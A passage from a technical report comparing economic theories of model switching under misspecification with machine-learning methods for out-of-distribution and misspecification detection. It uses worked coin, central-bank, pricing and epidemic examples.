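D(0.6‖0.9) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311

D(0.6‖0.4) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.081

The 40 per cent hypothesis has a log loss 0.23 lower per toss. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the data favour it by e^23, or about ten billion to one. The agent then expects to earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per toss by betting on tails, but loses 0.2 per toss on average.

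Learning makes this agent worse off. At the start, it puts the chance of heads at 65 per cent and bets on heads, which is profitable. If the first toss is tails, its estimate falls to 47 per cent and it switches to betting on tails. More tosses only strengthen its belief in the 40 per cent hypothesis, so it keeps betting on tails, although it would at least lose nothing by not betting.

Lanzani uses the coin to motivate one rule. The other rules below come from papers that use different examples, so applying them to the coin takes some interpretation.

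### An event that seemed too improbable

The agent in Ortoleva (2012), *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, follows Bayes' rule until it learns something it had considered very unlikely. It has several priors, each of which is a complete forecast, and a "prior over priors" ρ that says how plausible each one is. It also has a threshold ε, which is at least 0 and below 1. The rule has four steps:

1. Adopt the prior π with the highest ρ(π), and ignore the others.
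2. On learning that an event A has happened, look up the probability π(A) that the adopted prior gave it.
3. If π(A) is above ε, update π by Bayes' rule.
4. Otherwise, go back to the full set, adopt the prior with the highest ρ(π) × π(A), and update that one.

Ortoleva's 2010 working paper of the same title describes an investor who chooses a portfolio using an economic model and is then surprised by a financial crisis. Suppose the investor gives a plausibility of 0.9 to a calm model, in which a crash has a 1 per cent chance each year, and 0.1 to a turbulent one, in which it has a 30 per cent chance. When a crash comes, the calm model fails because 1 per cent is below the threshold of 5 per cent. The investor then multiplies each model's plausibility by the chance of a crash under that model. The calm model scores 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the turbulent one scores 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the investor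 adopts the turbulent model.

The investor's estimate of the chance of a crash next year jumps from 1 to 30 per cent. A Bayesian who averaged the two models would have gone from 3.9 to 23 per cent. Ortoleva designed the rule to produce this kind of overreaction, because many experiments and market studies have found that people overreact to unexpected news. The investor can also readopt a model that has failed. If the calm model had started with a plausibility of 0.99, its score would still be higher, and the investor would adopt it again.

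Ortoleva derives the rule from conditions on the agent's choices. The usual argument for Bayes' rule relies on dynamic consistency, which requires that learning A never reverse the ranking of two plans that differ only if A happens. Ortoleva replaces this with a weaker condition on ordinary events, which rules out circular revisions. For example, if learning A makes the agent certain of B, and learning B makes it certain of A, it must make the same choices after either. With a threshold of zero, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian that also has a plan for events it had considered impossible.

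Giving up dynamic consistency exposes the agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it accepts one by one and that together lose money whatever happens. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that the losses are small if the agent rarely changes its model. The investor's case illustrates why. Before the crash, the investor sells a ticket that pays 1 if crashes occur in both of the next two years, for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The investor also buys, for 0.003, a ticket that pays 0.3 if the first crash occurs. Both prices are fair under the calm model. If the crash comes, the investor collects 0.3 and uses it to buy back the first ticket, which is now worth 0.3 under the turbulent model. Either way, the investor loses 0.0029, which is the 1 per cent chance of a crash multiplied by the change in belief, 0.29.

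If the threshold is 5 per cent, no single coin toss can set off the trigger, because both hypotheses give heads and tails at least a 10 per cent chance each. The agent therefore keeps betting on tails and losing.

If A is instead the whole series of tosses, every series of six falls below the threshold, even if the 40 per cent hypothesis is true. The most probable series under that hypothesis is all tails, which has a probability of only 0.6⁶, or 4.7 per cent. The trigger works sensibly only if the agent learns a summary, such as "at least 60 heads in 100 tosses". The 40 per cent hypothesis gives this event a probability of about 4 in 100,000. Somebody has to choose that summary, and the agent can then move to the right answer only if one of its other priors contains that answer.

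### A test that the current model fails

Cho and Kasa's agent also uses one model at a time, but it accumulates evidence against that model. In each period it updates a running score,

T_n = T_{n−1} + g(Q_n − T_{n−1}),

where Q_n measures how large a change in the model's coefficients the latest data call for, and g is a small weight that prevents one odd observation from deciding the matter. If T_n rises above a limit, the agent drops the model and draws another at random. Model i has the probability

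e^(−φω_i) / Σ_j e^(−φω_j),

where ω_i is the variance of its forecast errors so far, and a larger φ favours good forecasters more strongly. Every model keeps some chance, including the one that has just failed. The limit starts high, because a newly drawn model needs time to adjust, and then falls.

The test compares the model only with the data, so it needs no rival model. But if the limit were fixed and the agent weighted all past data equally, even a true model would eventually fail, because repeated testing produces false alarms. Cho and Kasa's agent gradually discounts old data, and they set the limit so that failures are rare.

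Their main example is a simulated central bank, taken from work by the economist Thomas Sargent. The bank wants to keep both unemployment u and inflation π low, and minimises the average of u² + π². It believes in a Phillips curve, a stable trade-off in which higher inflation reduces unemployment:

u = γ₀ + γ₁π.

In the simulated economy, only unexpected inflation has this effect. Apart from random shocks, the true relation is

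u = u* − θ(π − x),

where u* is the natural rate of unemployment and x is the bank's inflation target, which the public anticipates.

Given its beliefs, the bank's best target is −γ₀γ₁/(1 + γ₁²). Suppose the natural rate is 5 per cent, θ is 1 and the target is 5 per cent. Unemployment then equals 10 − π plus shocks, so the bank estimates γ₀ as 10 and γ₁ as −1. The formula gives 10/2 = 5, the target the bank already uses. The model fits the data, but the inflation doesn't reduce average unemployment, which is 5 per cent at any target.

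Cho and Kasa ran four versions of the bank through the same series of shocks.

| What the bank does | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeps re-estimating the Phillips curve | Inflation climbs to 5 per cent, occasionally drops to zero, then climbs again |
| Tests whether the slope γ₁ is zero, and aims for zero inflation unless the test rejects this | Almost the same cycle |
| Averages the Phillips curve with a model that has no trade-off, using Bayes' rule | The bank trusts the second model for a while, then settles on the Phillips curve |
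| Uses one of these two models at a time, tests it and redraws after a failure | The bank abandons the Phillips curve, and inflation stays near zero |

The drops in inflation begin when a chance run of shocks makes the trade-off look weaker. The bank lowers its target, sees no rise in unemployment, and concludes that the trade-off is even weaker. In the fourth version, this rapid change in the estimates makes the Phillips curve fail its test, and the bank switches to the model without a trade-off. It keeps testing that model, but the model is so much less likely to fail that the bank almost never returns to the Phillips curve.

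Averaging fails because the second model is also wrong. It assumes that inflation and unemployment are unrelated, but unexpected inflation does reduce unemployment. The Phillips curve captures this correlation, so it fits the data better and ends up with all the probability, even though it leads to the worse policy.

The fourth bank's success is partly luck. Cho and Kasa say the failures that trigger a switch are in a sense false alarms, because each model can fit the data that arise while the bank uses it. The procedure favours the model that is hardest to reject, which need not be the one that leads to the best decisions. In their second example, a bank chooses between a Keynesian and a classical assumption and ends up with the wrong one.

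For the coin, a standard test of the 40 per cent hypothesis can stand in for theirs. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the gap between the observed and predicted shares, in standard errors, is

z = (0.6 − 0.4) / √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 4.1.

A gap this large would be very unusual if the hypothesis were true. Because z grows with the square root of the number of tosses, an agent that rejects the hypothesis at a z of 3 will typically do so after about 54 tosses.

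The random draw then works poorly, because the only alternative is the 90 per cent hypothesis. The average squared forecast error is 0.24 + 0.2² = 0.28 for the 40 per cent hypothesis and 0.24 + 0.3² = 0.33 for the 90 per cent hypothesis, where 0.24 is the variance of the coin. With φ set to 2, as in the bank simulation, the agent has a 52 per cent chance of redrawing the hypothesis it has just rejected. If it draws the other one, it bets on heads and earns money, but a new test rejects that hypothesis after about nine tosses. The agent therefore keeps switching and spends most of its time on the losing bet.

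Adding a 60 per cent hypothesis solves the problem. Its squared error is 0.24, which gives it a 36 per cent chance of being chosen in each draw, so the agent will usually find it within a few attempts, and it will rarely fail once in use.

### A rival that fits better

In Ba (2021), *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, the agent compares its model with a named competitor. It computes the Bayes factor,

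λ = (average likelihood of the data under the rival) / (average likelihood under the current model),

where each average runs over the model's parameters, weighted by their prior probabilities. The agent switches when λ exceeds a threshold α, which is greater than 1, and switches back only if λ falls below 1/α. Between these limits, it keeps whichever model it is using. Ba mentions a threshold of 20, which statisticians have recommended as the standard for strong evidence.

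This agent judges its model by whether the rival would have predicted the data better, whereas Ortoleva's agent reacts to improbable data as such. Any exact series of 100 tosses is extremely improbable under every hypothesis, but the ratio cancels most of that improbability.

Suppose the rival says that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and compare it first with the 40 per cent hypothesis alone. Each head multiplies the factor by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. Its logarithm therefore grows by 0.2 × ln 1.5 = 0.081 per toss on average. To reach 20, it needs

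ln 20 / 0.081 = 3.00 / 0.081 ≈ 37 tosses.

The exact average is slightly higher, at 40 tosses, because seven more heads than tails give a factor of only 17 and the agent has to wait for a lead of eight. It then adopts the rival model, bets on heads and earns 0.2 per toss. If the coin really landed heads 40 per cent of the time, the factor would have a (2/3)⁸ chance, or 3.9 per cent, of ever reaching 20.

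Ba's agent would switch sooner, because its current model contains both original hypotheses. Half of the model's prior probability is on the 90 per cent hypothesis, whose likelihood soon becomes negligible. The model's average likelihood is then about half that of the 40 per cent hypothesis alone, which doubles the factor, so the rival's likelihood needs to be only ten times that of the 40 per cent hypothesis. The same calculation gives ln 10 / 0.081, or about 28 tosses.

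This penalty for spreading the prior widely can also lead an agent to abandon a correct model. If the agent's model gives the true coin a prior probability of w, its average likelihood is at least w times that of the true coin. The factor favoring a rival model that contains only the true coin can therefore never exceed 1/w. If w is 0.1, the factor stays at or below 10 and the agent never switches. If w is 0.04, the factor tends to 25 and the agent switches to the simpler rival, even though its original model was correct.

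Ba proves a general version of this. A model can survive against every rival only if its prior puts a probability of more than 1/α on parameters that end up matching the data. Some wrong models meet this condition, but only where the agent's own actions produce data that the model predicts perfectly. This cannot happen with the coin, because the bet doesn't affect how it lands.

The choice of rivals matters too. If the only rival says 30 per cent, the agent never permanently leaves its losing bet, because that hypothesis, with a relative entropy of 0.192, fits even worse than 40 per cent. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, an earlier version of Ba's paper, shows that if the number of rivals is unlimited, the agent may abandon even the true model, because some rivals will fit the noise. In the coin example, suppose there is a rival for every possible chance of heads. The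 best-fitting one reaches a factor of 20 whenever the observed share strays about 2.4 standard errors from the truth, which is bound to happen in an endless series of tosses. Ba's results still hold if the agent considers a limited number of rivals and raises its threshold accordingly.

### Doubt by degrees

The three rules so far either keep a model or drop it. Lanzani's agent keeps its hypotheses and becomes more cautious as they fit worse. It measures the misfit by a log-likelihood ratio,

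LLR = ln(best likelihood under any distribution / best likelihood under the agent's hypotheses),

and sets an index of concern to

λ = LLR / (ct),

where t is the number of observations and c is a positive constant that says how tolerant the agent is. (This λ has nothing to do with Ba's.) The distribution in the numerator is free to match the observed frequencies, so nobody has to propose a rival.

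If one of the hypotheses is true, the index tends to zero. For a coin with a 40 per cent chance of heads, the log-likelihood ratio would average about 0.5 even in a very long series, and dividing by t makes that negligible. In the example, the ratio is about 8.1 after 100 tosses and grows by 0.081 per toss, so the index tends to 0.081/c.

The index affects how the agent values its actions. For each hypothesis q, the agent considers every other distribution p and takes the lowest value of

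(expected payoff under p) + D(p‖q)/λ.

The agent then averages these values over its hypotheses. The second term penalises distributions far from q. When λ is close to zero, the penalty is so large that only q matters, and the agent maximises its expected payoff in the usual way. When λ is large, the penalty hardly matters, and the agent prepares for the worst case.

Once the agent believes the 40 per cent hypothesis, the value of betting on tails works out as

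−(1/λ) ln(0.6e^(−λ) + 0.4e^λ).

Staying out is worth zero, so the agent stops betting when the value of betting becomes negative. That value reaches zero when 0.6e^(−λ) + 0.4e^λ = 1, which gives e^λ = 1.5 and λ = 0.405. At that point, the worst case the agent considers is the true coin. Under it, betting on tails loses 0.2 on average, and the penalty of 0.081/0.405 adds back 0.2, so the total is zero. The index tends to 0.081/c, which is above 0.405 if c is below 0.081/0.405 = 0.2, so in that case the agent eventually stops betting.

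| c | Long-run index | Value of betting on tails | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | bets on tails |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | bets on tails |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0 | is indifferent |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | −0.19 | stays out |

The agents in the first two rows keep losing 0.2 per toss, so the rule protects only an agent with a suitable c. Lanzani proves that a suitable c exists for any decision problem that meets certain conditions, mainly that the same hypothesis fits best whatever the agent does. With that c, the agent's average payoff will be at least roughly what it could guarantee itself, and will be close to the best possible payoff if its hypotheses are almost right. But no single c works for every problem, and an agent that knew how wrong its hypotheses were would have little need for the rule.

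Dividing by t also matters, because an agent whose index is LLR/√t becomes more and more worried about even a small error. Suppose the coin lands heads 45 per cent of the time, so betting on tails earns 0.1 per toss. The log-likelihood ratio grows by 0.005 per toss, and after about 6,200 tosses this agent gives up a profitable bet. Under Lanzani's rule, any c between 0.013 and 0.2 gives the better result for both coins. Lanzani compares the overanxious agent to people who expect a short series to match the true frequencies closely. An agent whose doubt fades faster than LLR/t behaves like an ordinary Bayesian in the long run and never stops betting on tails.

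Lanzani also cites evidence that people may doubt a model while still believing in it. In a study of complicated tax schedules, about 40 per cent of participants had beliefs that matched a simplified schedule with a single rate, but 20 per cent fewer acted on it. Caution about the simplified schedule would explain the gap, but so would other factors, such as inertia.

Ba's agent does best on the original coin, but only because somebody gave it the right rival model. Lanzani's rule doesn't need a rival model and can stop the losses, but the agent using it never learns that betting on heads would make money, and it still considers the 40 per cent hypothesis the best it has.

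### Evidence that no entertained model allows

Sometimes an agent observes something that all its hypotheses rule out. Bayes' rule is then undefined, because it would require dividing by zero. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study this case for causal models, which specify how some variables determine others and so predict the effects of interventions.

Their agent has what they call a conditional probability system, a set of beliefs for every possible body of evidence, including evidence it currently considers impossible. After an observation, the agent discards the models that could not have produced it. If any of the models it believed in remain, it updates in the usual way. Otherwise, it turns to the beliefs it held in reserve for the remaining models and weights each model by how well it predicts the observation. For the system to be coherent, the agent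 must treat the evidence as certain, and its beliefs for a smaller set of models must agree with its beliefs for any larger set, provided those beliefs give the smaller set some probability.

A story about a British governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras illustrates this. In the governor's model, a bounty makes people hunt the snakes, and the snakes disappear. In the true model, people breed snakes for the money and some escape. The governor expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but gets −5 because the number of snakes doubles. His model assigned this outcome zero probability, so he adopts the model with breeding and withdraws the bounty.

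The theory describes the change of mind but does not explain where the new model comes from, because the reserve beliefs contain it from the start. Halpern and colleagues say that these beliefs are the analyst's description of what the agent will do, and that the agent need not be conscious of them.

The trigger is also so strict that it would never fire in the coin example, because neither hypothesis rules out any series of tosses. Halpern and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent repeatedly chooses left or right. It considers two models possible: right succeeds 75 per cent of the time and left 50 per cent, or the reverse. In fact, both succeed 50 per cent of the time. If the agent keeps choosing right, the results fit the model in which left is better, so it switches to left. The results then fit the other model, so it switches back. It keeps switching forever without seeing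 anything that either model rules out.

An agent could also suspect in advance that its models are incomplete. Halpern and colleagues represent this by giving each action a probability ξ of producing something inexplicable, and by giving such a discovery a value v*. The action is then worth

ξv* + (1 − ξ) × (its value under the current models).

Suppose a discovery is worth 5, and an action has a 20 per cent chance of leading to one and is otherwise worth 1 under the current models. The action's expected value is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, so the agent will try it if its best familiar option is worth 1.5, but not if that option is worth 2. This kind of curiosity therefore affects behaviour mainly when the known options are poor. The chance of a discovery, ξ, and its value, v*, are both guesses about something the agent cannot describe.

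### Outcomes the agent had not thought of

Unlike the governor, whose reserve beliefs covered snake breeding, the agents in *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) discover possibilities that their beliefs did not include. They may learn of a new action, a new consequence, or a new link between an action and a consequence they already knew. The paper treats new actions and consequences as real expansions of the agent's world, while a new link gives positive probability to an event that previously had zero probability.

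Ordinary Bayesian learning rules out possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Karni and Vierø's rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it adds possibilities and scales down the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion. Suppose an agent believes that a coin has a 40 per cent chance of heads and a 60 per cent chance of tails, and then learns that it can land on its edge. If the agent gives the edge 10 per cent, heads falls to 36 per cent and tails to 54, which keeps their ratio at 2 to 3. The rule does not determine how much probability the edge should get.

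Keeping the old ratios is reasonable if the discovery is irrelevant to them. But it also preserves any mistake in them, so the agent in the coin example would still bet on tails after learning about the edge. Some discoveries also refute old beliefs, so Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the rule to let a discovery reduce the probability of an old possibility to zero. The governor needs this version, because learning how people respond to the bounty should end his belief that it will get rid of the snakes.

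## Where machine detectors and economists' triggers agree and differ

A machine detector and an agent in economic theory both measure how badly a model fits and react when the misfit passes some limit. The table pairs each of the main economic rules with the machine method that most resembles it. The pairings are original to this report, so each needs testing.

| Machine method | Economic rule | Shared idea | Main difference |
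|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a single input | Ortoleva's threshold | React to something too improbable | The detector rejects an input; the agent replaces its model |
| Test on a stream of data | Cho and Kasa's specification test | Accumulate evidence without a rival model | One looks for change, the other for misfit |
| Likelihood ratio with a background model | Ba's Bayes factor | Compare two models on the same data | Only the economic rival can take over |
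| Abstention | Lanzani's graded caution | Avoid risk when in doubt | Abstention depends on the input, caution on the model's record |
| "Unknown" class | Karni and Vierø's growing awareness | Make room for new possibilities | "Unknown" has no content; awareness adds a specific possibility |

### How far each pairing holds

A threshold on single inputs and Ortoleva's rule both respond to one surprise. Both also have the weakness that the result depends on how someone describes the observation, such as which coordinates they use for an image or whether they report single tosses or totals. They differ in how often they can react without causing problems. A detector that accepts 95 per cent of normal inputs raises a false alarm on about one in 20 of them, which is tolerable if it only sets those inputs aside. An agent that replaced its model at every alarm would never keep one for long, and Weinstein's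 limit on the resulting losses is reassuring only if replacements are rare. Engineers could tie a change of model to a rarer event, such as more than 100 alarms in 1,000 inputs when 50 are normal, but they would then be testing a stream of inputs rather than a single one.

Stream tests and Cho and Kasa's test both accumulate evidence against one model, but a conformal martingale tests whether the data have changed, while Cho and Kasa's agent tests whether its model fits. If the agent believes that a coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time, when the true figure has always been 60 per cent, the specification test typically rejects the 40 per cent hypothesis after about 54 tosses. A martingale with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising an alarm, because the coin never changes. A test for change can therefore protect a classifier only if someone properly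 checked the classifier before deployment.

Ba's Bayes factor is the closest mathematical relative of a test martingale. If the current model is right, the factor has an expected value of 1 at every point, like the wealth of a bettor in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. This chance is an average over the model's prior. In the coin example, an agent was certain to abandon a correct model, which is consistent with the bound because its prior gave the true coin a probability of only 0.04. With five rival models, the bound rises to 25 per cent unless the agent raises its threshold.

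The likelihood ratio in Ren and colleagues' detector has the same form as Ba's but a different purpose. Their background model only cancels the influence of irrelevant features and wouldn't be used to make predictions, whereas Ba's agent may adopt the alternative model. The ratio between a fine-tuned language model and its base is closer to Ba's, because Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suggest using it to decide which of the two models should reply. A poorly chosen alternative weakens all these comparisons, as in the coin and misspelled spam examples.

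Abstention and Lanzani's caution can be combined in one formula. Suppose a classifier earns 1 for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets nothing for refusing. Under Chow's rule, it should answer when its top probability p is at least 0.5. If it values answers as Lanzani's agent values bets, it should answer only when

p ≥ e^λ / (1 + e^λ),

where λ is the index of concern. The threshold is 0.5 when λ is 0, 0.73 when λ is 1, and 0.95 when λ is 3. Chow's rule takes the classifier's probabilities at face value, while this version trusts them less as the classifier's record gets worse. But it needs the correct answers to past inputs, and it raises the threshold for all inputs alike, including those on which the classifier is still reliable. Measuring λ is also harder for continuous data. Lanzani notes that an unrestricted alternative would then fit the observations infinitely better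 than any continuous model, so someone has to limit the alternatives.

The last pairing depends on how the "unknown" class works. Karni and Vierø's rule keeps the old possibilities in their old proportions. So does adding a logit to the softmax formula while leaving the other logits unchanged, as Rashid and colleagues propose. OpenMax changes the proportions. For the aeroplane in the earlier example, softmax made "cat" 20 times as probable as "truck", and OpenMax reduced this to 1.2 times. This seems reasonable, since the aeroplane's unusual pattern of logits also casts doubt on the comparison between cats and trucks. People do not always keep the old proportions either. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2024), in *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, found that decision makers eventually overhaul their model of the old world if a regime change is possible.

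An "unknown" class is in some ways closer to a catch-all hypothesis than to a newly discovered possibility. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) include a catch-all in their "open-minded" Bayesianism to stand for whatever is missing from the list of hypotheses. An agent that learns a coin can land on its edge has a specific new outcome to bet on, whereas an output of "unknown" indicates only that the classifier's other labels are doubtful.

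### Inputs, outcomes and rivals

Most detectors examine inputs, which arrive before anyone knows the right answer. Economic agents usually compare predictions with outcomes, as when a central bank checks its unemployment forecast. Only outcomes can reveal concept shift, such as the new microbe in the sepsis example. But if a hospital admits someone far older than any previous patient, an input detector can raise an alarm at once, while a test on outcomes must wait until the patient recovers or gets worse. WATCH is an exception because it monitors both inputs and errors.

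Economic rules also tend to need rival models, though at different stages. Ba's agent needs one to notice that anything is wrong, while the agents of Ortoleva and of Cho and Kasa need one only after rejecting their current model. Most machine detectors, like Lanzani's agent, need no rival but have no way to find a better model, so engineers have to look for one.

### When a wrong belief fits all the evidence

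An agent's actions determine what it observes, so its beliefs can be wrong about everything it never tries without any observation contradicting them. This problem is central in economics, but standard detection benchmarks leave it out, because the next image in a benchmark does not depend on how the classifier labelled the last one.

Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The agent's action is the best one given its belief, and the belief correctly predicts the outcomes of that action. Ba gives the example of investors who are so pessimistic about the stock market that they stay out and never learn otherwise. Extreme optimists do trade, so they gradually learn what the market is really like. In Ba's theory, such equilibria allow some wrong models to persist against every competing model.

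A Berk-Nash equilibrium is weaker than a self-confirming equilibrium because the belief only has to fit the outcomes as well as the agent's hypotheses allow. The agent who keeps betting on tails is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but the excess of heads is still visible, so a specification test or a good rival model can expose the error. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent's model explains the outcomes of the chosen action perfectly, so there is no misfit to detect and Lanzani's index of concern falls to zero.

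Concern can return if the agent changes its action. In Lanzani's account of monetary policy, a central bank's models explain the results of a conservative policy well, so its concern fades and it tries a more aggressive policy. The models explain the results of that policy badly, so the bank's concern returns and it goes back to the conservative policy. The cycle then starts again.

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, show that an agent can get stuck even if its model contains the truth. In their main example, a firm chooses a level of advertising x and observes sales of

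y = α + βx + noise.

The firm knows the form of this equation and learns α and β by Bayes' rule. Advertising costs x²/2, so a firm that estimates the slope as b and maximises each period's profit chooses x = b.

Suppose α and β are both 10. The best advertising level is 10, which gives average sales of 110 and a profit of 60. Now suppose the firm believes that α is 26 and β is 8. It chooses 8 and expects sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. Actual sales average 10 + 10 × 8 = 90, so the forecast is right, but the profit is only 58. The firm overestimates what it would sell without advertising and underestimates what advertising adds. Any belief that α is a and β is b fits equally well if a = 10 + 10b − b².

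The firm's estimates keep moving slightly with random variation in sales, and each change in b changes the level of advertising. These small changes reveal little about the true slope, because the information an observation adds is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the current advertising level and the past average. With so little new information, b hardly moves, and the next gap tends to be small too.

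Kaji and colleagues show that the gap is multiplied each period by a random factor that averages about 1, and that this tends to shrink the gap. For example, if the factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, one period of each leaves 0.75 of the gap, and fifty of each leave less than a millionth. The shrinkage slows as information accumulates, but they prove that the total information about the slope stays finite.

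The firm therefore ends up with a wrong estimate of the slope with probability one, for almost every true value of α and β. The result also covers pricing, monetary policy and automated systems, under two main conditions. The decision rule must be smooth when the agent is nearly certain, and the action must respond to changes in the estimated slope that leave the predicted outcome unchanged. A rule that always aims for a fixed outcome violates the second condition and can lead the agent to the truth with high probability.

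In a simulation, 2,000 firms began with the same prior, centred on the true values, and differed only in the random shocks to their sales. After 5,000 periods, 56 per cent overestimated their sales without advertising and 44 per cent underestimated them. Testing the model would not help, because the model is correct. A firm needs to vary its advertising on purpose. Alternating between one unit above and one unit below its preferred level would keep adding information about the slope, at an average cost of 0.5 per period.

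Random experimentation does not always help if the models are wrong. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a model at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if that model were true. Suppose a shop's average revenue is 10 at a low price and 12 at a high price. One of its models predicts 10 at the low price and 7 at the high price, and the other predicts 5 and 12. The low price looks better under the first model and the high price under the second, and each model accurately predicts revenue at the price it favours. If individual results vary by only about 1, the shop will almost certainly settle on whichever price it tries first, so it has an even chance of losing 2 per period for ever.

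Conversely, Dai and colleagues prove that the agent's beliefs never settle if each model's recommended price produces data that favour the other model. Halpern and colleagues' agent, who switches endlessly between left and right, has models of this kind.

The machine counterpart is a system whose decisions determine which correct answers it receives. Dai and colleagues mention platforms that observe engagement only with the content they recommend. Similarly, suppose a lender rejects everyone in a certain group because its model predicts that 30 per cent of them would default. If the true rate is 5 per cent, no repayment record will reveal the mistake, and a test of the model's errors will cover only accepted applicants.

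The lender could gather evidence by approving a few members of the group at random. With 20 such loans, the chance of at most one default would be 74 per cent at the true default rate, but less than 1 per cent at the rate the model predicts. An input detector has an advantage here because it can check applications even when the lender rejects them. It can show that the lender has no repayment records for people like these, but not how many would repay.

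### Evidence that the learner ignores

An agent may also receive the evidence it needs and discard it. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, study people who neglect information that seems irrelevant under their mistaken model. For example, someone who is sure that coin tosses are independent needs to remember only the number of heads. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, 100 tosses give 50 heads, the average for a fair coin. The order of the tosses would expose the error, but this person has not recorded the order.

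*Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) applies the idea to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a high draw is likely to be followed by a low one. People could discover their mistake by comparing second draws that follow high first draws with those that follow low ones. But their theory implies that they can make good decisions without recording the two groups separately, so they don't.

A classifier that learns only what separates its known classes has a similar blind spot. Li and colleagues' network, for example, gave dogs almost the same features as cats. Both the person and the network keep what helps with their task and lose what would show that the task has changed. But the person neglects information because of a belief about what matters and could start recording it at any time, while the network has no such belief and would need different training to learn the missing features.

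### Wrong simulators as out-of-distribution data

Unfamiliar inputs and wrong hypotheses are usually separate problems, but in simulation-based inference a wrong hypothesis can make the inputs unfamiliar. Many scientific models exist only as computer programs. An epidemiologist can simulate an outbreak for any infection rate, but often cannot calculate how probable the observed cases are at that rate. Neural posterior estimation instead trains a network on thousands of simulated outbreaks with known parameters. Given real data, the network returns a probability distribution for the parameters. If the simulator is wrong, the real data may be unlike anything in the training set.

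The consequences can be worse than in ordinary Bayesian inference. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes software for this kind of inference, explains that a converged conventional sampling algorithm still gives the posterior that Bayes' rule implies for the wrong model. A network, however, may give an answer that corresponds to no Bayesian update of that model. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of a rare Category 5 storm, for which a network might confidently infer parameters that underestimate the peak surge.

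Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, developed a detector for such cases:

1. Train one network to reduce each simulated data set to a short list of numbers, and a second to infer the parameters from that list. Penalise the first network if its lists do not follow a standard Gaussian distribution.
2. Reduce the real data in the same way.
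3. Measure the distance between the real and simulated lists.
4. Compute the same distance for fresh simulated data, and raise an alarm if the real distance exceeds 95 per cent of these.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(z, y)],

where z and z′ are lists from simulated data, y and y′ are lists from real data, and k measures how similar two lists are. If the real lists resemble each other more than they resemble the simulated ones, the distance is large. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

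Schmitt and colleagues tried this on a model of how quickly people make simple decisions. They replaced 10 per cent of the simulated reaction times with fast guesses, slow responses, or both. The table compares the distance with the error in the network's answer, measured against a conventional sampling algorithm.

| Reaction times | Error in the posterior | Distance from simulated data |
|---|---|---|
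| Clean | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| With slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| With both | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| With fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The detector gave larger warnings when the answers were worse, without needing the correct posterior. In another experiment, networks estimated the two means of a two-dimensional Gaussian, a task that requires keeping only two numbers from the data. A network that kept two could not detect that the data had the wrong variance or contained a different kind of noise, partly because it discarded the aspects of the data that these problems affected. A network that kept four detected both problems, but they also distorted its estimates more.

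Schmitt and colleagues tested whether the detector could recognise output from three faulty versions of a simulator of the early COVID-19 pandemic in Germany. With one simulated epidemic, it detected the version without public health interventions 99.8 per cent of the time, the one without reporting effects 79 per cent, and the one without a "carrier" stage of infection 63 per cent. With five epidemics, it detected almost all the faulty output, but a country has only one epidemic to observe. The real German data from March and April 2020 passed the test, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the model was well specified. That conclusion is too strong, because with one epidemic the test fails to detect the lack of a carrier stage more than a third of the time.

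Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, combine a test that needs no alternative model with a Bayes factor. They train a normalising flow on a simulator's output to estimate how probable any data set is under that simulator, averaged over its parameters. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets less probable than the real one. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two simulators' estimates for the real data.

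They applied both to a 1971 influenza outbreak on the remote island of Tristan da Cunha, where 273 of 284 people fell ill, 92 of them twice. One of the seven models they compared ruled out reinfection, yet the test did not reject it (p = 0.149 after correction for the seven tests). The Bayes factors did give strong evidence against it compared with five of the other models. The two best explanations were that people remained vulnerable for a while after recovering and that the virus mutated.

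The comparison was more sensitive here because it tested specific ideas about what might be wrong. But it only ranks the listed models, and the best of them may still be false. Like other low-density alarms, the p-value can miss anomalous data that are unusually simple. The flow also couldn't handle all 59 daily counts from the outbreak, so Chatha and colleagues replaced them with 20 averages, which may have removed some of the evidence.

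### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response is to abstain on the input that caused the alarm. This leaves the model unchanged, so a false alarm means only one lost answer. It suits isolated anomalies, but after a lasting change the system may end up abstaining on most inputs.

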